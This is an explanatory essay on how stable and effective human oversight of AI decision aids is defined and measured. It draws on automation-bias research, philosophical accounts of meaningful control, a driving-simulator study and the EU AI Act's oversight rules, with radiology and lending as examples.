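# Human control over AI decision support: what makes it stable and how it is measured

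## What it means to control a decision that an AI helps to make

People now make many decisions with help from an AI system. Software marks a suspected tumour on a mammogram, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, or rates the risk to a child after a call to a welfare hotline. Each of these systems is a decision aid, meaning that it recommends, scores, flags or drafts but leaves the decision to a person. That person, the operator, receives the output and makes or approves the decision.

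Legislators and the companies that build AI decision-support systems commonly present the operator as the safeguard against the system's mistakes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes human oversight as the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. But a person can have that authority and still make no difference. *Humanwashing* (2026) discusses policy scholar Ben Green's complaint that those who prescribe human oversight assume, without checking, that people can do it.

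*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist in an emergency department who reads a CT scan of a patient's head. An AI tool has already highlighted suspect regions and given a probability of bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist reviews the images together with the tool's marks and writes the report that the emergency doctors act on. The paper lists a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment as things that can go wrong.

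### Authority, effect and reasons

Saying that the radiologist controls the diagnosis can mean that she has the authority to decide, that she affects the result, or that she affects it for good reasons. She may have the authority to decide but not affect the result, or she may affect it but not for good reasons.

Authority is the easiest part of control to establish. Hospital rules give the radiologist the final decision, and she may ignore all of the AI's marks on the screen. Anyone could confirm this from her job description without watching her work.

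A radiologist who would sign whatever the tool proposes does not affect the diagnosis. But an operator in control need not disagree often. When the tool is right, a careful radiologist agrees with it, and the report is the same as it would have been without her. Her control depends on what she would have done if the tool had been wrong. The override rate, the share of recommendations that operators reject, therefore reveals little on its own. Older software for mammograms illustrates this. It produced more false marks than true ones, and in a study by Freer and Ulissey, which *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* summarises, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Yet the number of cancers they found rose by 19.5% after they began using the software.

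A person can also change the outcome for the worse, as when a radiologist dismisses a real bleed because the tool raised three false alarms that morning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why trainee radiologists revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, others trusted the AI more than their first judgment, and the rest gave another reason or an unclear one, with the cases spread fairly evenly. These revisions all look the same in the patient's file, but only the trainees who noticed an overlooked finding had a reason that came from the image. When trainees changed only their stated confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. The proportions are rough because the trainees reported their own reasons, and people do not always know why they changed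 their minds.

Nominal oversight means that a person has the formal authority to reject the AI's output, whether or not they can use it well. Effective oversight means that the person can notice when the output is wrong, which gives them a good reason to reject it, and acts in time to change the result. Timing matters a great deal in the head-scan case, because a correct reading does little for a patient whom the hospital has already sent home.

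Routinely clicking "approve" is the standard example of nominal oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that having to approve every decision, and doing so without real judgment, does not make someone an overseer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same failure, in which people appear to carry out their supervisory duties while giving up independent judgment. Sources differ somewhat on whom to call an overseer. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reserves the word for someone outside the ordinary chain of decision who monitors it and can step in. By that definition, a radiologist who signs every report is a participant, and a senior colleague who audits her reports is an overseer. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar line, but they also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as exercising oversight in real time. Whichever label is used, when an organisation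 relies on a person to catch the AI's errors, it makes sense to ask whether that person can.

Whether a person controls a decision depends largely on the organisation they work in. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions that the organisation has to meet. Operators must know that they may override the system, and their training must include cases in which it is known to be wrong. They need to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Where managers measure throughput, overriding must not harm operators' careers. Suppose the radiologist's department counts scans read per hour, and each disagreement with the tool takes ten minutes to document. She still has the formal authority to override the tool, but she looks slow whenever she uses it. Researchers have also proposed formal criteria for control, which go further than such lists.

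Gaube and colleagues judge how effective oversight is by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They distinguish three levels, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine so that the pair outperforms either alone. A standard based on harm can mislead about control, even though harm is what patients care about. For example, a hospital with an excellent tool will miss few bleeds even if its radiologists have stopped looking for them.

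### Why capable operators miss errors

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic account of how a trained person with full authority comes to miss errors. She wrote about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator's skill has been fading from lack of use. When an experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output, the output settles quickly after a few adjustments, while under an inexperienced operator it swings back and forth around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also lose knowledge of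 the process, because people easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results.

Watching the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" if the plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, since the operator then has no better standard to check them against.

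The radiologist's position is only partly like the plant operator's. If the hospital lets the tool handle the obvious cases on its own, she is left with faint and ambiguous bleeds and loses the ordinary scans that kept her in practice. If she still reads every scan in full, she gets far more practice than the operator does, so the argument applies less strongly to her.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from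 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often, but they do show that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. The bias may arise in two steps. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a computer's mark on the image first draws the reader's search away from other areas, and may then sway the judgment of whether a mass is cancerous. Evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. Earlier studies found that explicit briefings about the risk did not reduce the bias, but *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found, in experiments with a fictitious diagnostic task, that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI.

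Complacency is a failure to check an automated system because the operator assumes it is working and attends to something else. A radiologist shows complacency when she skims an unmarked scan and misses a bleed that the tool also missed, whereas following a false mark is automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices show it, and practice does not eliminate it. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer of them detected the conflict than when controllers did the whole task manually.

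Loss of situation awareness is a deeper problem than inattention, since an operator may be paying attention and still not understand what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will come next. People who monitor a system instead of doing the task tend to lose all three, which is known as being out of the loop. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley discusses, 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent. The radiologist would have the same problem if she knew what the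 tool had marked and felt well informed, but had not formed her own view of the whole scan.

### The control problem

Evidence from other industries suggests that these weaknesses are worst where the AI is most reliable. The philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors use the term "control problem" for people's tendency to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident when they supervise a reliable system. An aid that fails often keeps its operator alert, as the old mammogram software did by making radiologists judge one false mark after another. If an aid is right 99 times in 100, a radiologist who reads fifty scans a day has about one error to catch every two days, and the correct results in between encourage them to stop looking. Zerilli and co-authors divide the problem into four strands, three of which they take from Bainbridge: the operator may be unable to understand how the system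 works, to keep paying attention, or to stay in practice. They concentrate on the fourth, the difficulty of staying sceptical, which Bainbridge mentioned only briefly but other researchers have since studied.

They drew their evidence mainly from aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, and argued that it also applies to machine learning. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues does not quite fit their account. The system was wrong in twelve of forty cases, which should have been often enough to keep readers on guard, but the readers followed it anyway. A plausible explanation is that operators respond to how reliable a system seems. A radiologist who does not learn the true diagnosis has little to judge the system by except its reputation and first impressions.

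Zerilli and co-authors think that nothing removes the tendency directly, so they look for ways around it. One is to give the machine only the parts of a decision that it handles almost perfectly. New Zealand's public accident insurer used 12 million past claims to design such a system. Its algorithm can accept simple claims but cannot decline any, and staff handle everything it does not accept. Another approach, which Zerilli and co-authors consider promising, is the catch trial, an error planted to keep the operator alert. Bainbridge had warned against raising the failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Both may be right, depending on how often the planted errors appear and whether operators learn afterwards which ones they were.

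For high-stakes decisions, their general rule is not to use a system until it is significantly better than a human expert, because complacency then does little damage. This is a reasonable claim about harm, but following the rule does not restore human control. If a nearly perfect tool misses one bleed in ten thousand and the radiologist no longer checks the scans herself, she oversees it in name only, however good the hospital's record is.

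### From effective oversight to stable control

All of these difficulties develop with use. A radiologist may catch every planted error in her first week with the tool and few of them a year later, so an assessment of her oversight should state when it was made. Control engineering describes this kind of change in terms of stability. IEEE's *Stability* defines a system as stable if it returns to or stays near a reference state after a disturbance, and unstable if it moves away. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) illustrates the idea with the governor of a steam engine. When the load drops, the engine speeds up, and a pair of spinning balls connected to the shaft swings outward. A linkage then closes the throttle and the engine slows until the balls come back together, which keeps the speed roughly constant whatever the load.

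Engineers distinguish staying near a target from returning to it. Let x(t) be the system's distance from its target at time t. The system is Lyapunov stable if, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that starting with |x(0)| < δ guarantees |x(t)| < ε at all later times. It is asymptotically stable if x(t) also approaches zero. For the radiologist, x might be the gap between the share of the tool's errors that she should catch and the share that she does catch. If the gap widens after a run of night shifts, Lyapunov stability means that it stays within bounds, and asymptotic stability means that it also closes once she has rested.

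Stable control is effective control that lasts through repeated use and survives disturbances. This is a working definition, since researchers have not agreed on one. The engineering is an analogy, because no equation describes a radiologist's behaviour as equations of motion describe a machine's. People also have to choose the target, by deciding how many missed errors a hospital can accept. The analogy is most useful for understanding feedback. The governor measures the engine's speed at every moment, whereas a radiologist who approves a wrong output may hear of it weeks later or never, and without that signal nothing pushes her back towards the target. Feedback can also overshoot. Åström and Murray note that it can cause oscillation, and something similar happens with trust, which drops sharply after an aid's first visible failure and recovers slowly. In the meantime the radiologist may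 reject marks she should have accepted.

Some disturbances come from outside the operator. The most direct is a wrong output, and an operator who cannot withstand it has no effective control to begin with. A heavier workload is harder to see because the tool performs as before while the radiologist has less time for each scan. Complacency appears when operators have competing tasks.

Other disturbances change the parts of the system, a problem engineers call robust stability. A supplier may update the model, or the tool's accuracy may change as the hospital's scanners and patients change. Over months, the radiologist has learned where the old version tended to err, and she concentrates her checks there. Endsley points out that users may not be aware of such a change, let alone adjust to it. The operator also changes over time, through habit and lost practice, and no single event prompts a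 review. Some of these effects may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, skills that later operators could not be expected to have. A radiology department whose staff all trained before the tool arrived could be in the same position.

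## Three accounts of what control requires

Stable control is effective control that lasts, so any test of it depends on how effective control is defined. Researchers have proposed several definitions, three of them detailed enough to apply to a particular job.

A loan officer, for example, handles applications from small businesses. An AI system gives each application a credit score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for applicants who are more likely to repay. The bank recommends refusing anyone below 60, but the officer decides. A bakery scores 48 because its sales fell by a third last spring. The system does not process letters, but the file contains one from the owner, who explains that the council had dug up the street for ten weeks and that sales have since recovered.

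### Four conditions on the person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they derive four conditions a person must meet to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The loan officer has it if her approval releases the money. If head office reverses every approval below 60, her "approve" button is in those cases what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. An unattractive option can still be real, so an override counts even if it leads to an awkward talk with her manager.

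Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation. The officer has to know that the score may be wrong about the bakery, what she can do about it and what would happen if she did. She does not need to know how the software calculates the score, as long as she knows that it leaves out the letter.

A person has self-control when she can decide on any of the courses of action open to her and then carry it out. Severe lack of sleep removes it, as does a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. The failing attention that Bainbridge described in plant operators is an example of this loss.

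Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. An officer who overrides high scores to keep out applicants of a certain ethnicity has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to do harm. Ordinary incentives can also undermine fitting intentions. If a bank expects an officer both to bring in profitable loans and to catch unfair scores, she may neglect the unfair scores when correcting them would cost the bank money.

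Sterz and colleagues claim that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. They also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control make someone morally responsible for an outcome. Her oversight is therefore effective exactly when she is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. It follows that a bank cannot fairly blame its officer for the loans if it doesn't give her time to read the files.

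The claim that the four conditions are enough is hard to test. Suppose that a trained, rested and well-meaning officer overlooks the bakery's letter. Perhaps she lacked epistemic access, but then the only evidence that she lacked it is the mistake itself. If she did have access, the four conditions were not enough. Sterz and colleagues accept some vagueness on purpose, because jobs differ in how much knowledge and power they require. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given job needs.

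The conditions are more useful for diagnosis. Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors and mark which conditions each one tends to help or harm. For example, seeing the score first makes the officer notice evidence that agrees with it, which weakens her epistemic access, so the bank might have her record her own view beforehand. Accountability may make her more careful, but if only overrides require a written report, she may let a wrong score stand to avoid writing one. Sterz and colleagues also compared their conditions with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and found little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions.

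### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many states and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because a person in the loop may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or may have no way of understanding what the system can do.

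Their theory adapts an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have causes, provided that they can recognise and respond to reasons and that the decision is really their own. Someone who acts after being brainwashed fails the second requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into two conditions on a system:

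- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and use.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2021) requires this person to have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system's behaviour and possible effects.

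In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), Kozlovski explains that "system" covers the people and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. The bakery's letter is a reason to lend, and the bank's lending tracks that reason if the officer reads the letter and acts on it, even though the software cannot. If she stops reading letters, tracking fails even though the software has not changed.

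Tracing concerns who can answer for the refusal. The bank cannot satisfy it by writing the officer's name into a policy. Kozlovski discusses a hypothetical manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of an accredited system. The manager has good grounds for believing that the system is fair, but it is biased against Black women. He knows that he is rejecting the applicant but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Tracing requires someone better placed to know this. At the bank, it could be an analyst who tests the credit score for bias and accepts responsibility for how it behaves.

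### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski objects that tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, will favour one action, when often they do not. In cases of what he calls reasons underdetermination, the reasons show neither that one option is better nor that the two are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. A person torn between them would probably still be torn if the law firm raised its offer slightly, whereas if the two careers were equally good, any small advantage would decide the choice.

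Kozlovski mentions business loans as a case where this matters. Suppose a bank has money for one more loan. A bakery would keep six people employed on a declining street, while a software firm is more likely to repay but plans to move abroad. A credit score ranks them anyway, because it puts every applicant on one scale.

Kozlovski examines several proposals for making tracking workable and finds that none deals with the problem. One has the system respond only to good reasons, rather than whatever motivates people, but good reasons are often the ones that leave a choice open. Another sets moral boundaries on where the system operates, but hard choices remain inside them. A third ranks reasons by how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. If the ranking gives each reason a number, it always yields an answer, but only by relying on a unit of measurement that may not exist.

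The objection affects tracing too, because understanding a recommendation often means knowing the reasons behind it. If the software's explanation for recommending the software firm is its steady revenue, the officer has a reason in the firm's favour but does not know why it outweighed the bakery's six jobs. Kozlovski thinks such an explanation may be enough for assigning blame, where the main task is to rule out clearly bad reasons. It does not allow the officer to justify the choice to the baker. And if the officer sees that either loan would be reasonable, she may stop contesting the score, which leaves the software to decide every close case.

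How serious this is depends on the decision. A radiologist who misses a bleed on a head scan has made a mistake whatever her values are. But two loan officers can disagree about the bakery without either being mistaken, so nobody can count their errors in such cases. Tracking can still identify clear failures, such as a refusal that ignored the letter, but it often cannot establish that a particular loan was right.

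### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that people who warn about losing control to AI rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and someone who wins a fair lottery does not control the draw, because she could not win reliably.

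Chin and colleagues call whoever sets the goals the "entity" and whatever the entity uses to reach them the "system." The two can overlap, since the bank's system includes its officers and the credit score, and each officer is also an entity with her own goals. Any claim about control therefore has to specify who is in control and at what level. The bank may control its overall losses while the officer has no say over individual loans.

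Chin and colleagues name four aspects of control, the first of which is goal-setting. Suppose the bank wants to lend its whole small-business budget and have no more than 3% of the loans default. It must be able to set that target and to change it, for example when a recession puts 3% out of reach.

It also needs a working control loop, in which it senses what is happening, decides, intervenes, and then senses the effect. The officer's loop is slow because a bad loan may take two years to default. It is also partly broken because if she refuses a sound business, she will probably never find out, since there is no loan for it to repay.

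Goal alignment means that the goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. If the bank pays the officer for each file she completes, she has a reason to hurry, which works against the bank's target for defaults.

The cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby formulated the remaining aspect, requisite variety, in 1956. Variety is the number of different possibilities, and Ashby's law holds that a system needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose a room should be at 20°C, the outdoor temperature is 10, 0 or −10°C, and without heating the room is as cold as the outdoors. A heater with settings that add 10, 20 or 30 degrees can always bring the room to 20°C. Without the highest setting, the room reaches only 10°C on the coldest days, however good the thermostat is.

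The law has a simple numerical form when any single response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, as it does here. With D possible disturbances and R available responses, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below D/R. If there are three temperatures and three heater settings, every temperature can lead to the desired outcome. With only two settings, D/R is 3/2, so there must be at least two outcomes, and one of them is a cold room. Speed matters too, because a thermostat that takes readings too rarely cannot keep the room at the desired temperature, however powerful the heater is.

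Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. A powerful heater locked at half power has more intrinsic than effective variety, and only effective variety counts towards control. The loan officer can approve, refuse, offer a smaller loan, ask for security or request more documents. If she has four minutes per file, or trusts the score, she will approve applicants who score above 60 and refuse those who score below it. She then refuses both the bakery on the dug-up street and another bakery that scored 48 because its customers are leaving for good. Her intrinsic variety is unchanged, but her effective variety has fallen because she no longer treats different cases differently. Researchers who use entropy to measure an operator's share in a decision count possibilities in a related way.

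Variety and alignment often conflict. If the bank forbade overrides, every officer would follow its policy, but none could help the bakery. More discretion would let officers respond to unusual cases, but it would also let a careless or prejudiced officer do more damage.

### An officer who gets good results without understanding the tool

The three accounts differ on whether a loan officer is in control if she follows the score every time, has no idea what goes into it and has the lowest default rate in the branch. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the bank is in control of its default target, and so is the officer if she wants low defaults. The definition requires the person or system making the decisions to have a good model of the environment, but the software can supply that model.

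By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the officer's oversight is ineffective because she does not know enough to notice a wrong score, and her record does not change that. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the bank's lending may be under meaningful human control even though the officer contributes nothing to that control. This requires that the score respond to the right reasons, and that the analyst who tests it understand it and accept responsibility.

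The three accounts disagree partly because one assesses a person, another a whole system, and the third whoever set the goal. When a bank relies on the officer to catch the score's mistakes, Sterz and colleagues' conditions fit the question best, because her default rate reflects only the quality of the score. Chin and colleagues could reply that she lacks requisite variety and will fail as soon as unusual applicants arrive. That is a good reply, but the bank would have to examine how she makes decisions to find this weakness, since it does not appear in her results.

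The accounts also differ on whether control depends on morality. Suppose a bank sets out to refuse applicants from one ethnic group and reliably does so. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the bank is in control of that goal, because the definition does not require the goal to be good. But the bank fails the tracking condition because it disregards moral reasons that apply to its decisions, and an officer who shares its aim lacks fitting intentions.

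### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that regulators and standards use "control" and "oversight" loosely, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is supervising a system properly. They reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or while a system acts, in order to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. Oversight meant to prevent a failure needs some means of control, because noticing a problem does not stop it.

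The loan officer exercises control in this sense when she corrects a score before the bank decides. A colleague who reviews a sample of refusals every quarter exercises oversight. Effective oversight by an operator, as most writers use the term, is therefore closer to what Manheim and Homewood call control. The label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In their example, a person inspects the products of an automated factory line. She oversees the system from outside if it consists only of the line, but she is part of its control if it includes her.

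Manheim and Homewood doubt that a human in the loop provides much protection by default, because an organisation may not have built its process to use or respect that person's judgment. They want developers and deployers to argue, for each risk, that the supervision is sufficient, and to document how it can fail. They consider the ability to detect failures essential to every form of oversight. An officer who cannot tell a wrong score from a right one fails that requirement, whether her job title is controller or overseer.

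### What the accounts imply about time

Sterz and colleagues define their conditions for a person at a given moment, so an officer who meets them in January may not meet them in June. They mention one way this can happen, the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness", and suggest that it could be a failure of self-control or a change in the person's intentions.

Tracking and tracing can lapse in the same way. If the analyst who understood the credit score leaves the bank, nobody meets the tracing condition until someone else learns how the score works.

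Chin and colleagues give change a more central role. Their control loop runs repeatedly, entities must be able to revise their goals, and goals that were once aligned can drift apart. They point out that variety that is sufficient today may not be later, and that people's decision-making skills may decline after long use of AI. But the framework is conceptual and includes no estimate of how fast a bank's officers will lose their skills.

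Manheim and Homewood give the most practical advice, which is that operators should reassess how a system is supervised whenever its use changes. A self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain is no longer safe if parents start sending their children to school in it. The bank would face the same problem if it began using a score built for established shops to judge online start-ups. This reassessment would not catch an officer who has gradually stopped reading letters, because the bank is still using the score in the same way. In her case, the routine reviews that Manheim and Homewood also recommend matter more.

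### Testing meaningful control in a driving simulator

Any of these definitions is difficult to turn into a measurement, as a driving study from Delft University of Technology illustrates. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) starts from four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had derived from tracking and tracing. The system should stay within a defined moral domain. People and the system should have compatible representations of each other and of the situation. People should have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Each of the system's actions should be linked to someone who is aware of their responsibility.

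Twenty-four drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets steered a simulated car along a rural road at a fixed speed. They repeatedly had to move into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. After one manual run, each driver completed eight runs with automated steering, in random order. In four of these, the driver and the automation turned the wheel together (shared control). In the other four, the automation steered until the driver applied enough force to take over completely (traded control). In every automated run, the car headed for a motorcyclist without warning the driver and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened.

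After each run, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including statements about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. George and colleagues left out the moral domain, which was the same in both modes. They also recorded behaviour, such as reaction time, how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other, and how often the driver took over. They tested 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour.

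The only prediction that held was that drivers would feel less understood by the car the more their steering conflicted with the automation's. Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported *more* control, a statistically significant result but the opposite of what was predicted. With 15 tests, chance alone could easily produce one result this strong (p = 0.014), so it needs repeating. The result for steering conflict (p = 0.001) is firmer.

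Drivers reacted faster under shared control and also tended to rate it higher for control. This does not fit the idea that the slow reactions came from complacency, with drivers who felt in control paying less attention. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They also point out that the car followed a recorded path and did not adapt to its driver, so it never understood anyone. Some drivers felt understood simply because the steering put up little resistance.

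Drivers did behave differently in the two modes. Under shared control, they reacted faster, used less maximum force, took over more often and kept a longer minimum time to collision, all as George and colleagues had predicted. The results did not support their other four predictions about the modes, such as smoother driving under shared control.

If these results hold up, asking loan officers whether they feel in control would not tell a bank whether they actually control their decisions. The evidence is still thin, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university community. They had been told to expect errors and met one in every automated run, whereas an operator with a reliable aid may go for days without seeing any. Each person drove for only about 14 minutes in the measured runs, which is too short for habits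 to form or skills to fade.

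## The European Union's requirement of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, the first major law on AI, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk, including systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. The Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a bank buys software to score personal loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The loan officer who reads the scores is neither, but both parties have duties that concern her.

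These rules still apply to the bank if the officer makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

### What Article 14 requires of the provider

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, first requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. The Article does not define "effectively", but it states that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality.

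Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the software company could hide the credit score until the officer has recorded her own view, or instruct the bank to have a second officer review a sample of refusals.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

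- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output, which the Article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

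These duties only require the provider to make oversight possible, so a provider can meet them even if the officer never overrides a score. The clause on over-reliance is the weakest, even though it singles out systems that make recommendations for people to act on. It requires only that she can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and someone who knows about automation bias may still have it. The Article also does not require anyone to check a year later whether she can still do what she could do at the start.

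The last paragraph is much more specific but covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law may treat the second check as disproportionate.

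### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This partly reflects the fact that control depends on the organisation. But it is unclear whether four minutes per file counts as "necessary support", because the Article sets no standard for time or workload and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

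Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that financial law already imposes on them. Deployers must inform people when a high-risk system helps to make certain decisions about them, including those on loans and jobs.

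Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. These logs could help anyone studying human control, but an employer that deletes them after six months cannot compare a recruiter's overrides with how the people she hired performed in their first year.

### When the duties apply

Neither Article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I). Under the original timetable, every part of the Act would have applied by August 2027. The legislators said they postponed the Articles mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that are supposed to assess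 compliance were late.

The rules cover a system that a provider put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore use an old scoring system for many years without either Article applying.

### How anyone would test for compliance

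There is still little official guidance on testing. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. The *Digital Omnibus* directs the Commission to cover Articles 14 and 26 in such guidelines.

Technical standards are further along. In August 2026 DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft of a European standard on human oversight and invited comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias", so the drafters evidently think that awareness of the bias is not enough. Biometric identification gets about three pages, but the testing clause shares a single page with the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure.

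*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors might test human oversight. They could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had adequate training, has been told about over-reliance and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but the loan officer could pass after an afternoon's training and miss every wrong score the next day. Auditors could instead watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they notice bad outputs and override the ones they should, which amounts to a wrong-advice test.

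Such studies need people trained in experimental methods, and results from one bank may not apply to another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. They leave open how often to repeat the assessment, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choices in hindsight.

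Automation bias is also hard to prove in a legal dispute, because showing that an officer relied too much on a score requires knowing what the right decision was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, points out that this is often uncertain where fairness is concerned. The provider may have built the software around one definition of fairness, and it is unclear whether the bank's overseer has to accept it. Views of what is fair may also change while the system is in use. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, expert testimony appears to be the only workable way to prove such bias. That seems right for contested loans and job applications. A test using a head scan with a known bleed that the AI failed to mark could supply much stronger evidence, although a court would probably still need an expert to explain it.

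### Decisions based solely on automated processing

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision at all, whereas Article 14 concerns how well a person can oversee a system.

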